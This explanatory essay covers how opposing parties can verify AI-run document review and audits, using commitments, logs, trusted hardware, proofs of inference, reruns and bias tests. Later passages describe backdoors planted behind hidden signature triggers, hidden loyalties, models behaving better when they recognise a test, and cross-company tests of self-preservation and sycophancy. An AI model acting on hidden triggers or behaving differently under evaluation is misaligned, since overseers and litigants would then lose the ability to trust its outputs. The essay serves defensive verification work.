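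The holder labels the batch, and the third party finds the cut that best fits those labels. It sends the seeker every document the holder called responsive and every document above the cut. Then it goes down the rejected documents below the cut and sends the i-th one with probability c ÷ i, or with certainty if c ÷ i is more than 1. Documents just below the cut are therefore the most likely to be checked. If the seeker finds a responsive document among them and the court agrees, the seeker receives the whole batch.

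Let e be the number of documents that the best possible cut gets wrong, n₊ the number of responsive documents in the batch, and n₋ the number of irrelevant ones. The parties choose a tolerance k of at least 1 and a small failure probability δ. Whatever the holder does, with probability at least 1 − δ,

recall ≥ 1 − (e + k − 1) ÷ n₊

If the holder labels honestly, the average number of irrelevant documents that the seeker sees is at most

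(2 + 2e ÷ k) × ln n₋ × ln(1 ÷ δ) + e

Suppose a batch of 1,000 contains 100 responsive documents, the best cut gets 10 documents wrong and δ is 1%. With k = 1, recall is at least 90%, but the seeker may see up to 699 of the 900 irrelevant documents on average. With k = 10, that limit falls to 135, but the guaranteed recall falls to 81%. Dong and colleagues also prove that a protocol that matches the recall of the best cut on every possible batch must, in the worst case, reveal on the order of log₂ N irrelevant documents, or about ten for a batch of 1,000.

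A holder can still hide low-scoring responsive documents at little risk. With k = 10, c is about 18, so a terse email ranked 800th below the cut has only about a 2% chance of reaching the seeker. The guarantee also covers only one batch at a time. Dong and colleagues do not prove it for the whole review, and the seeker cannot check documents that never enter a batch.

The tests used two requests from a 2009 public exercise with 723,537 documents, in 30 batches of 1,000. Compared with full disclosure, in which the seeker sees every document in every batch, the protocol had the same recall and revealed up to 50% fewer irrelevant documents. A looser version, in which the holder reports only where the cut should be, lost up to 10% of recall but revealed less than a third as many irrelevant documents as full disclosure. The simulated holder always told the truth, so the tests measured how many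 irrelevant documents an honest holder would reveal, but not how often the protocol catches a dishonest one.

The seeker still sees many documents it has no need for. On one request, it saw about 20% of the irrelevant documents in the batches, or roughly 5,600, although the whole collection had only 2,154 responsive ones. By comparison, the court in the FTC's case against Uber ordered a sample of 300 documents.

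Bhandari and Shan propose a gentler response to mistakes. When the seeker catches one, the holder corrects the label and the protocol starts again. If each round reveals at most 6 irrelevant documents, the holder would reveal at most 300 over 50 mistakes. They also allow the best classifier to make up to L errors, which lowers the guaranteed recall to 1 − L ÷ n₊.

This formula gives little assurance at the error rates of current document review. At the liberal setting, aiR's 169 errors outnumber the 73 responsive documents in the sample, so the formula would guarantee nothing. At the strict setting, an overlap of 42% implies at least 58 errors for every 100 responsive documents, so the guarantee could not exceed 42%. The 2024 protocol would have another problem with aiR, because it needs scores that rank documents fairly exactly, and aiR's offer only two usable cut-offs.

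### When the seeker can collect its own data

The plaintiffs depend on the manufacturer for every email they see. Computer scientists have also studied an easier situation, in which the party checking a result can gather data independently. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, give the example of a client who pays a company to train a model. The client wants to know whether the model is nearly as good as the best one of its kind, without repeating the work. Formally, the client should accept a model h only if

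error(h) ≤ lowest possible error + ε

The client can draw its own labelled examples and question the company, which may lie.

If a perfect model exists, the client only has to test h on about 1 ÷ ε² examples, however complicated the model is. Checking h is harder when even the best model makes mistakes. An error rate of 15% may be close to the best possible or far from it, so the company has to prove that no other model would do much better.

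The proof is short for a cut on a line. Suppose the company identifies a group of responsive documents below position a and a group of irrelevant documents above position b, where b is no lower than a. Each group makes up 10% of the data. Any cut that classifies the upper side as responsive must misclassify all of at least one group, so its error is at least 10%. The client needs only a few examples to confirm the size of each group.

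For rules made of d such cuts, the client needs roughly √d examples, while learning the rule takes about d. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the client can be sure only that the error is at most about twice the lowest possible. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a family of rules for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives further cases in which checking needs less data than learning.

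The plaintiffs cannot draw emails from the manufacturer's servers, but a third party could draw a random sample for both sides. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method that would then reduce how many documents the plaintiffs' side has to read. Suppose the manufacturer claims an elusion rate of 1% when the true rate is 3%. The third party draws 10,000 documents from the null set, and the manufacturer must label them all. To make the labels match its claim, the manufacturer has to mislabel about 200 responsive documents. A checker who reads 150 of the 10,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabeled document. In general, detecting a difference of g between the claim and the truth takes about 1 ÷ g² sampled documents, but the checker reads only about 1 ÷ g.

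This test cannot distinguish an honest difference of opinion from a lie. Couteau and colleagues have a version that allows for disagreement, but it works only if g is more than twice the share of documents on which the two sides would honestly differ. In the Redgrave sample, the expert and the first-pass reviewers differed on about 100 of 1,000 documents, so a claim would have to be wrong by more than 20 percentage points for the method to detect it. Reviewers would probably disagree less often within the null set, but even if they differed on only 2% of it, the method could not distinguish an elusion rate of 1% from one of 3%.

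## Confirming that the agreed system did the agreed work

The plaintiffs may negotiate a fair prompt and still receive the output of a different one. The review runs on computers that the manufacturer's side controls, and the plaintiffs cannot tell from a sample of rejected emails which prompt rejected them. Someone could use an earlier draft, send half the collection to a cheaper model, or change a few dozen labels by hand afterwards. To rule this out, the parties can lock the inputs before the run, log every call to the model, obtain evidence of what ran, and rerun a random part of the review.

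### Fingerprints before the run

SHA-256, the function that Midjourney used to select its random records, can also turn a file into a short string called a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Before the run, the manufacturer computes a fingerprint for the prompt, the settings and each of its million emails, and sends the fingerprints to the plaintiffs. It should add a secret random number to each email before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise the plaintiffs could guess a short message such as "Call me", compute its fingerprint and look for a match. The manufacturer can also build a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one string represents the whole collection. To prove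 later that a particular email was in the collection, it needs to show only about twenty other strings.

If the manufacturer then edits an email or switches prompts, its files will no longer match the fingerprints. But fingerprints do not stop the manufacturer from privately trying many prompts first and committing to the most favourable one.

Fingerprinting the model is harder because Relativity's tools use OpenAI's models, and the manufacturer does not have their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The manufacturer can record a version name, but OpenAI would have to publish the fingerprint. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind, where a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

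The worst gap, as in the critical points protocol, is a mailbox left off the list, because every later check starts from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with states that might hide AI data centres. It separates checking declared work from finding undeclared work, which needs different evidence, including interviews and whistleblowers. For emails, that evidence could be the mail server's own message counts, a backup made before the lawsuit, or testimony from the technician who exported the files. If the server recorded 48,000 messages for a sales manager and the list contains 31,000, the plaintiffs can ask about the other 17,000.

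### A log that is hard to rewrite

During the run, the software can log each call on its own line, with the time, the fingerprints of the email and the prompt, the model version, the score and the label. Each line also includes the fingerprint of the line before it, so deleting or editing one line changes the fingerprints of all the later ones. If the manufacturer sends the plaintiffs the latest fingerprint every evening, it cannot change earlier days' entries without the plaintiffs noticing. This would strengthen the log that the *Cerebras* protocol requires.

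A neutral expert can then check that every email on the list has exactly one line. A missing line means the email was skipped, and two lines mean it was run twice, perhaps because somebody disliked the first score.

However, the operator's software writes the log, and it could record a label the model never gave or leave out calls made with logging turned off. The log commits the operator to an early account of the review, but the plaintiffs still need evidence that the account is true.

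### Hardware that signs for what it ran

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and it can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded. The signing key stays inside the hardware, and the hardware's maker certifies the key.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such an environment to test AI models when the developer will not share the model and the auditor will not share the test questions. The environment creates an encryption key and attests to its program and the key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then each encrypts its material so that only this environment can open it. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints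 of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

In the price-fixing case, the manufacturer would load its emails and the agreed prompt, and the software supplier would load the model. The plaintiffs would receive a signed statement linking every label to those inputs. The manufacturer could no longer substitute a prompt or alter a label without detection, unless it defeated the hardware's security. But the environment can attest only to the emails it received, so the statement would not reveal the missing mailbox.

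Cost used to be a serious objection. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon servers without graphics chips. They paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The sealing only about doubled the price, and the lack of a graphics chip accounted for the rest of the increase.

Newer hardware can seal the graphics chip as well. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which this slowed models by less than 7%. In the paper's own tests, producing the signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time. Those tests used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that everything would fit on one chip, but the slowdown no longer looks like a reason to refuse sealing.

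Having to trust the hardware's maker is a better reason for doubt. Researchers have broken sealed environments, for example by inferring secrets from how long a calculation takes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the environments is enough to expose the emails.

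### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip maker. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, runs the model, and attaches a proof that this model turned this input into this output. Whoever checks the proof does not need the weights and learns nothing about them.

The checker also doesn't repeat the calculation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is a cheap way to check a product. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Multiplying the tables in the usual way takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

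A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only about 3n² steps, and if C is wrong anywhere, a random r will almost certainly reveal the error. Proof systems extend random tests like this one to every step of the model's computation.

The tests need exact arithmetic, but ordinary language models round their numbers, and rounding makes the order of additions matter. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. The order can depend on the software and on how many requests the server is processing together (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. The same email can therefore score 2 today and 3 tomorrow, even if the prompt and model stay the same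 and the software always picks the most likely word.

Solberg removed the problem by rebuilding models to use only whole numbers, so that the same input always gives the same output. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, was rebuilt this way, its next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard text. The rebuilt version scored 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, and the original scored 83.2%. Opposing parties would have to test their prompt on the rebuilt version, because it is in effect a slightly different model.

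Proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about six weeks. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a run of 4,096 tokens through the larger Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. The proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the runs, and proving a 4,096-token run costs about 6.4 cents.

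If each email and its prompt came to 4,096 tokens, proving a million labels would cost about $64,000 and take a hundred chips 11 days. In *Da Silva Moore*, by comparison, having people review 40,000 documents would have cost $200,000. However, a million of Solberg's proofs would fill about 140 terabytes, and they are not zero-knowledge, so the plaintiffs could learn something about the emails by checking them. A neutral expert could check them instead, and could ask for proofs of only 3,000 randomly chosen labels, which would cost about $200.

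Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights, produces much smaller proofs, and works on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token, which would be enough for a yes or no but not for the model's reasons. Solberg notes that it handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and the longest prompts Relativity aiR allows would exceed that before the model reached the email.

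Other methods give up some certainty for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate numbers in a run, then reveals a few along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM needed 388 seconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its commitments add about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters. Such checks may miss a single instance of cheating, but they will probably catch an operator that cheats often.

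The kind of cheating a method is meant to stop matters a great deal. Song's system checks random parts of an ordinary, rounded run, mainly to catch providers that secretly save money by using a smaller model or skipping steps. At the default setting, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song also excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has paid for the full calculation. This exclusion matters because a manufacturer hiding an email would be willing to pay for the full calculation and then change a 3 to a 2 in the output.

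### Running a random part again

Rerunning a random sample of the emails can catch that change. After the manufacturer has committed to the complete log, the plaintiffs supply a random number that determines which lines to check. A neutral expert or a sealed environment then reruns the corresponding emails, since the plaintiffs are not entitled to read them all.

If somebody altered 1% of the labels, 300 reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one altered label. For the same chance of catching one of ninety altered labels among a million, the expert would need about 33,000 reruns. That is even more emails than an elusion test would need to find one of ninety hidden ones, but a machine can do the reruns. If the stakes justify it, the expert could rerun the whole collection for roughly the price of the original review.

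Some labels will change even if everybody is honest, so the parties should measure how many before the review starts. Suppose they run a test batch twice and 1% of the labels change. In 3,000 reruns, the expert should expect about 30 changes, and 60 would be hard to explain. The expert should also check the direction of the changes, because honest changes are equally likely to go either way. If 25 out of 30 go from "not responsive" in the log to "responsive" in the rerun, the expert should be suspicious, because chance alone would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 6,000 tries.

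A careful cheat would alter only the labels of emails near the cut-off, where a changed label looks like noise. The expert could respond by rerunning each email with a changed label twenty times. If an email scores 3 in nineteen runs but its logged score is 2, chance could explain one such email but not forty.

Reruns require continued access to the same model. Methods such as TOPLOC and DiFR allow for rounding differences and check more than the final label, for example by comparing numbers from inside the model or repeating its random choices. But Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the full input and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. The vendor could do the rerun, but it may have retired that version by the time the dispute reaches a judge. The protocol should require the vendor to keep the version available until the case ends.

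### Detecting a substituted model

Reruns can also show that the operator used a cheaper model, if it did so often enough. Suppose honest reruns change 1% of labels, while the cheaper model disagrees with the agreed one on 6%. If the operator used the cheaper model throughout, 300 reruns would produce about 18 changed labels instead of 3. If it used the cheaper model for only one email in fifty, the share of changed labels would rise from 1% to 1.1%, and the expert would need more than 100,000 reruns to detect the difference reliably. Song likewise says that customers cannot detect rare substitutions from the text of the answers alone.

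The model's written reasons may help identify it better than its labels do. Solberg gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to several versions of another open model, Qwen3-32B. The original got 93.9% right, and a compressed copy, of the kind companies use to save money, got 94.2%. Those scores are too close to tell the two apart, but 324 of the compressed copy's answers opened in a chatty, step-by-step style, compared with 92 of the original's. With a difference that large, a hundred answers would usually be enough to distinguish them.

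Solberg was measuring accuracy, not trying to catch substitutions, and the other Qwen3 model in the study never used that style. Before relying on such habits, an expert would have to find out which ones distinguish the agreed model from its likely substitutes.

### A sealed model as the neutral third party

If the parties trust the sealed environment, they could use the model inside it in place of a neutral expert. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for problems that are too loosely defined for ordinary cryptography. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and what may go in and come out. The environment retains none of the data afterwards.

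In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, but the business does not want to show the regulator its systems. The two approve a prompt together. The model reads the business's code, can access its database, and can output only YES or NO.

In the price-fixing case, each side could give the model information that it would never give the other side, as it could with a neutral operator. The environment would release only labels. The model would still depend on the manufacturer to mention Dan.

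Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Plain language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that the model computed the "right" answer. In their small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when checking solutions to a colouring puzzle. That model is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but proving correctness is still difficult.

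Both sides will want to inspect the model, which favours one with public weights. But anyone with the weights can experiment in private to find wording that fools it. If the manufacturer knew which model would read its files, a dishonest employee could test small edits to a damaging email until the model rejected it. The parties can reduce this risk by fingerprinting the emails before they choose the model, so that later edits can be detected.

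The answers themselves can leak secrets. Duddu and He, who built a working version of the proposal, had three models answer questions about documents that contained sensitive names and dates. When the questions were designed to extract those details, the unprotected models revealed them in 59% to 100% of their answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Leaks fell to between 1% and 3%. The check took 8.6 seconds, several times as long as generating the answer, and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. The leak rates count only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, so the real rates may be higher.

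A bare label reveals much less than a written answer. But a plaintiff who could keep submitting new prompts could extract facts one yes or no at a time, so the prompt should stay fixed after both sides approve it. A bare label also gives a party that thinks the model made a mistake no reasons to challenge. The environment could store the reasons and release them only to a judge.

### A faithful run that still favours one side

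The system could pass all of these checks even if its model favours one party. The model might have been trained on thousands of flattering articles about the manufacturer, or it might interpret a prompt more generously when the text says that the manufacturer's lawyers wrote it. Its developer might also have a stake in the dispute. Microsoft, for example, owns LinkedIn and is a major investor in OpenAI, whose models Relativity uses. A plaintiff opposing LinkedIn could reasonably ask for a test for bias, although these ties do not show that the model treated LinkedIn's documents leniently.

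Strict rules prevent an agent from favoring its own side only in some cases. In the travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The checking program blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating, without needing to detect the motive. But the contract accepts any hotel rated 7 or more, so the agent could still choose a hotel rated 7 that pays commission over one rated 9.

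The parties can test for favouritism by swapping names. They take, say, 2,000 emails and make a second copy of each in which the manufacturer and another company trade names throughout, including in the prompt, email addresses and signatures. The model labels both copies. Most pairs will get the same label, and the expert looks only at those that don't. If b emails are responsive only under the other company's name and c are responsive only under the manufacturer's, the expert calculates

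z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If the names make no difference, z should fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Suppose the labels differ for 60 emails, 42 in one direction and 18 in the other. Then z is 3.1, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 tests. A split of 33 to 27 gives a z of 0.8 and is no cause for concern.

Paired tests like this can detect small differences. Solberg used the same formula to compare the original Qwen3-32B with its whole-number version on the mathematics problems. The original solved 54 problems that the whole-number version missed, and the whole-number version solved 31 that the original missed. This gave a z of 2.5, although the two versions' overall scores differed by only 1.7 percentage points.

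Swapping the companies' names can also change what an email means. If only one of the two companies makes steel, an email about its steel prices makes no sense under the other's name, and a model may still recognise a famous company from its products. A third set of copies with invented names for both companies would help to separate favouritism from confusion. To test whether the prompt's stated author affects the results, the parties can run the same prompt three times, attributing it to the manufacturer's lawyers, then to the plaintiffs' lawyers, then to nobody. If the attribution makes a difference, they can leave it out.

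Mirrored documents test for a different bias. The parties write pairs of nearly identical emails that help opposite sides, such as "We agreed to hold at 40" and "We refused to hold at 40". Both concern the alleged price deal, so the plaintiffs have a right to both. If the model regularly finds the refusals and misses the agreements, its errors favour the manufacturer, whatever the cause. With 200 pairs, the expert can use the same formula, counting the pairs in which the model found only one email. Because lawyers have to invent these emails, the model might recognise the test and behave better on them than on real ones.

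The expert can avoid that problem by running the agreed prompt on real emails with a second model from a different developer. The expert then collects the emails on which the two models disagree and has people read a random selection without knowing which model gave which answer. Some disagreement is normal, as it was between LLaMA and Qwen. The plaintiffs should worry if the agreed model's mistakes mostly concern emails that would hurt the manufacturer, while the second model's mistakes are spread evenly.

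Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because they could share a bias, as the models in Shashank's programming tests made the same mistakes. The comparison is more useful if the second developer has no stake in the case, or a stake opposite to the first developer's.

### What testing cannot find

A developer could hide a preference much more effectively than with a crude bias towards a company's name. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test.

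The construction relies on digital signatures, which anybody can verify but only the owner of a secret key can create. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier and adds a hidden check. If certain details of the input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. In an email, those details might be a pattern of spaces and punctuation that no reader would notice. Testers without the key could try billions of emails without producing a valid signature, so they would never see the model misbehave. Finding a trigger would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

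That proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A second proof covers only certain simple learning methods, but it shows that the attacker can hide a backdoor even from someone who examines all the weights and the training data.

In document review, whoever planted the backdoor would need help from somebody who could put the trigger into the right emails. If the manufacturer fingerprinted its emails before anybody chose the model, nobody could add triggers later. A rule that favours the manufacturer's name is not this kind of backdoor, because the name itself is the trigger and swapping names could reveal it.

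The proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but they don't show that every backdoor is so well hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws that distinction in its title for backdoors that attackers create by adding bad examples to the training data. It also cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them first. In a document review, the parties might have another model rephrase each email before the agreed model reads it. This would probably remove a trigger made of spaces and punctuation, but it could also change the wording that makes an email responsive.

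Researchers are also looking for hidden loyalties, which are trained tendencies to serve a particular person or organisation while appearing neutral. In one type of exercise, one team trains a secret aim into a model and other teams try to discover it by questioning the model, studying its internal activity and searching its training data. Teams with access to the weights and the data have a considerable advantage over those that can only ask questions, which is usually all litigants can do with a closed model.

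Litigants can at least choose a model whose developer has no interest in the outcome, and a version of it whose fingerprint became public before the dispute began. Nobody could have trained that version with this lawsuit in mind, although it may still favour a company that appears often in its training data.

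## Audits: when the examined side knows the test

In a lawsuit, the emails usually exist before anybody writes a prompt, but a company that expects an audit every year has time to prepare for it.

Suppose a company and its auditor agree that the auditor's AI will go through next year's payments and flag any above $10,000 that only one manager signed. The company then knows which rule to follow and can object if the AI starts reading its product plans. But a dishonest manager also knows to split a $30,000 payment into four of $7,500. Secret instructions would make this harder, but then the company could not check that they were relevant or fair.

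The dilemma is much less serious for last year's payments, because a company that hands over fingerprints of its records before it sees the instructions can't rearrange them later without detection. It is serious when the examined side can still change what the auditor will examine, such as future payments, a car design or an AI model.

### Volkswagen's test mode

US regulators measured a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Manufacturers need a standard test to know what to build, and regulators need one to compare cars. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. It weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount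 of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen installed software that could recognise an emissions test in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. The software could not detect this test because it was a normal drive.

### What a limited number of questions can establish

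A company can also game an audit by answering every question honestly and changing its system afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its result would stay accurate after such a change.

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor wants to know its parity gap, the share of applicants approved in one group minus the share approved in another. The auditor can submit applications and see the decisions, but cannot look inside the model. After the audit, the lender may switch to any other model that makes the same decisions on those applications. Those decisions must stay the same because the auditor could resubmit the applications and notice a change.

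Random sampling would work well if the lender never switched models. Estimating the gap to within ε takes on the order of 1 ÷ ε² questions, however many applicants there are. But an estimate that is accurate for the current model may be far off after a switch. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor asks about a random half of one group, and the lender can still move the gap by up to 50 percentage points by changing its decisions on the other half.

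The auditor can do better if it knows what kind of model the lender uses. If the lender ranks 1,000 applicants by credit score and approves everyone above a single cut-off, the auditor can ask about the middle applicant, then the middle of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on. The auditor can locate the cut-off in ten questions, and any other cut-off would contradict at least one answer.

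Most modern models are far more flexible than a single cut-off. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out what happens if the lender's type of model can produce any combination of answers at all. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. The range of parity gaps still open to the lender after the audit is

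range = 2 − (q₁ + q₀)

Before the auditor asks anything, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. Any new model must repeat the old answers, so only decisions on the remaining applicants can change the gap. The lender gets the largest gap by approving all of these applicants in the first group and refusing all of them in the second, and the smallest by doing the reverse. The difference between these two extremes is (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₀), which proves the formula above.

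Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 300 in the first group and 700 in the second, and the auditor asks about 10% of each group. The range is still 1.8. If those 100 answers showed no gap, the lender could later create a gap of 90 percentage points in either direction. Even after the auditor had asked about 950 applicants, 95% of each group, the range would be 0.1.

The lender's answers do not appear in the formula, so the auditor gains nothing by basing each question on the last answer. Only the number of questions about each group matters, and random sampling does as well as any cleverer method. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the lender uses.

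Godinot and colleagues then tested four common kinds of model on three datasets, auditing 10% of each. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. The most flexible tree-based models left close to the maximum room on two of the three, and a language model is more flexible still. These are worst-case figures, since a lender that approved everybody in one group would soon lose money. But a much smaller change could still be illegal, and the audit would not rule it out.

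Preventing the lender from switching models is more effective. If the lender commits to one model and proves that it keeps using it, for example with trusted hardware, an auditor can estimate the gap to within about 4.4 percentage points by asking 1,000 random questions about each group, however flexible the model is.

### Lying during the test

That calculation assumes the lender answers truthfully. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) considers a developer that receives a question about one person and returns its model's decision about somebody else. A lender could also use one rule for auditors and another for customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to control emissions differently in laboratory tests than on the road.

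The parity gap is especially easy to fake. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains that it depends only on the decisions, not on their accuracy for each group. A lender could pass by approving a random 60% of the applicants the auditor submits. The auditor can catch this by including applicants whose earlier decisions it already knows. If 200 people have shown the auditor their refusal letters and the lender now approves 120 of them, those approvals contradict its earlier decisions.

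The auditor could also hide which questions it is asking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) builds an audit on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one. A lender, for example, cannot prepare special answers for the applicants being checked if it doesn't know who they are.

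*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes an audit that uses a company's real decisions instead of special test questions. The company commits to a model, and the checker holds a fingerprint of every query and answer. The company later proves that the parity gap across all these decisions is below an agreed limit, without revealing them. Knowing every detail of the test in advance doesn't help the company cheat, because it can pass only by keeping the gap small among its actual customers.

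This is probably the best solution to the dilemma when the harm shows up in everyday use and somebody can count it. It is little use for rare, catastrophic failures, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon, because nobody wants to wait for real cases.

### Secret questions under an agreed method

For those dangers, the parties still need test items, but they can agree on the method without sharing the items. The agreement would state what the test measures, what kinds of items it contains and how many, who grades the answers, and what counts as failure. The auditor writes the items and gives the company only a fingerprint of them. After the test, the auditor reveals the items so the company can check them against the fingerprint and challenge any that fall outside the agreed method.

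The auditor then needs new items for the next audit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reusing the same items makes two years' results easy to compare, but the company will have seen them. Fresh items written to the same specification are a reasonable compromise, although one year's set may be harder than another's.

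Secrecy also gives the company a reason to corrupt the auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company that colludes with one of several auditors examining the same system. Methods that discard outlying results, such as taking the median, limit the damage. If four auditors find gaps of 11, 12, 12 and 13 points and a fifth reports zero, the average falls to 9.6 but the median is still 12.

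Alternatively, the two sides could jointly approve a large pool of items, say 20,000. After the company commits to its model, both sides contribute to a random number that picks, say, 500 of them for the test. Neither side can steer the draw, and the company has already had its chance to object to bad items. But the company could train its model on the whole pool, and a flexible model could learn to behave well on every item in it and badly elsewhere. The pool therefore has to be varied enough to make that difficult, or somebody has to write part of it after the company has committed.

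Each side could also supply half the items. The company knows which situations its system meets every day, while the auditor will include the ones the company would rather avoid. They should report the two halves separately. If a model fails 4 of the company's 200 items and 28 of the auditor's 200, the overall failure rate of 8% hides the difference between 2% and 14%. The company may have prepared the model for its own half, or the auditor's items may be unfair. People who don't know who wrote which item could judge whether the 28 items the model failed fit the agreed method.

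None of these designs stops a system from noticing that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect tests, but a language model may learn to do this without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Secret test items therefore also have to resemble ordinary work, as test documents planted in a review do.

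### Two AI companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic looked for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, among other things. Both companies published their results in August.

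The company doing the testing set the questions, ran the tests and kept the answers, so it produced its own evidence. The exercise covered only models that were already public. Each company still depended on the other's cooperation, because both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude through a public interface, which gave it the model's answers but not its weights.

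A company that tests a rival's model using only its old tests could make that model look safer than it is. OpenAI tested Claude by replaying user messages from conversations in which a user tries to talk the model into breaking its instructions. People working for OpenAI had developed these conversations by attacking particular models. Claude did very well, even better than o3. OpenAI wrote that this was to be expected, because the examples targeted its own models, and that other models might have weaknesses the tests didn't cover.

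Grading also affected the results. In one test of attempts to bypass safeguards, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. Which behaviour is better depends on how much a refusal should count against a model, and two opponents would want to settle that before seeing the scores.

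OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and said it was not aiming for exact comparisons. The exercise seems worthwhile as a way of finding weaknesses, but neither company had to pass. If a licence had depended on the result, they would have had much more reason to argue over every item.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In October 2026 it published a review of the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had in effect set the questions, because it wrote the claims that METR assessed. One of these claims was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

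Anthropic also held the evidence the reviewers used. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For a review in 2025, METR had also received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and had interviewed key employees.

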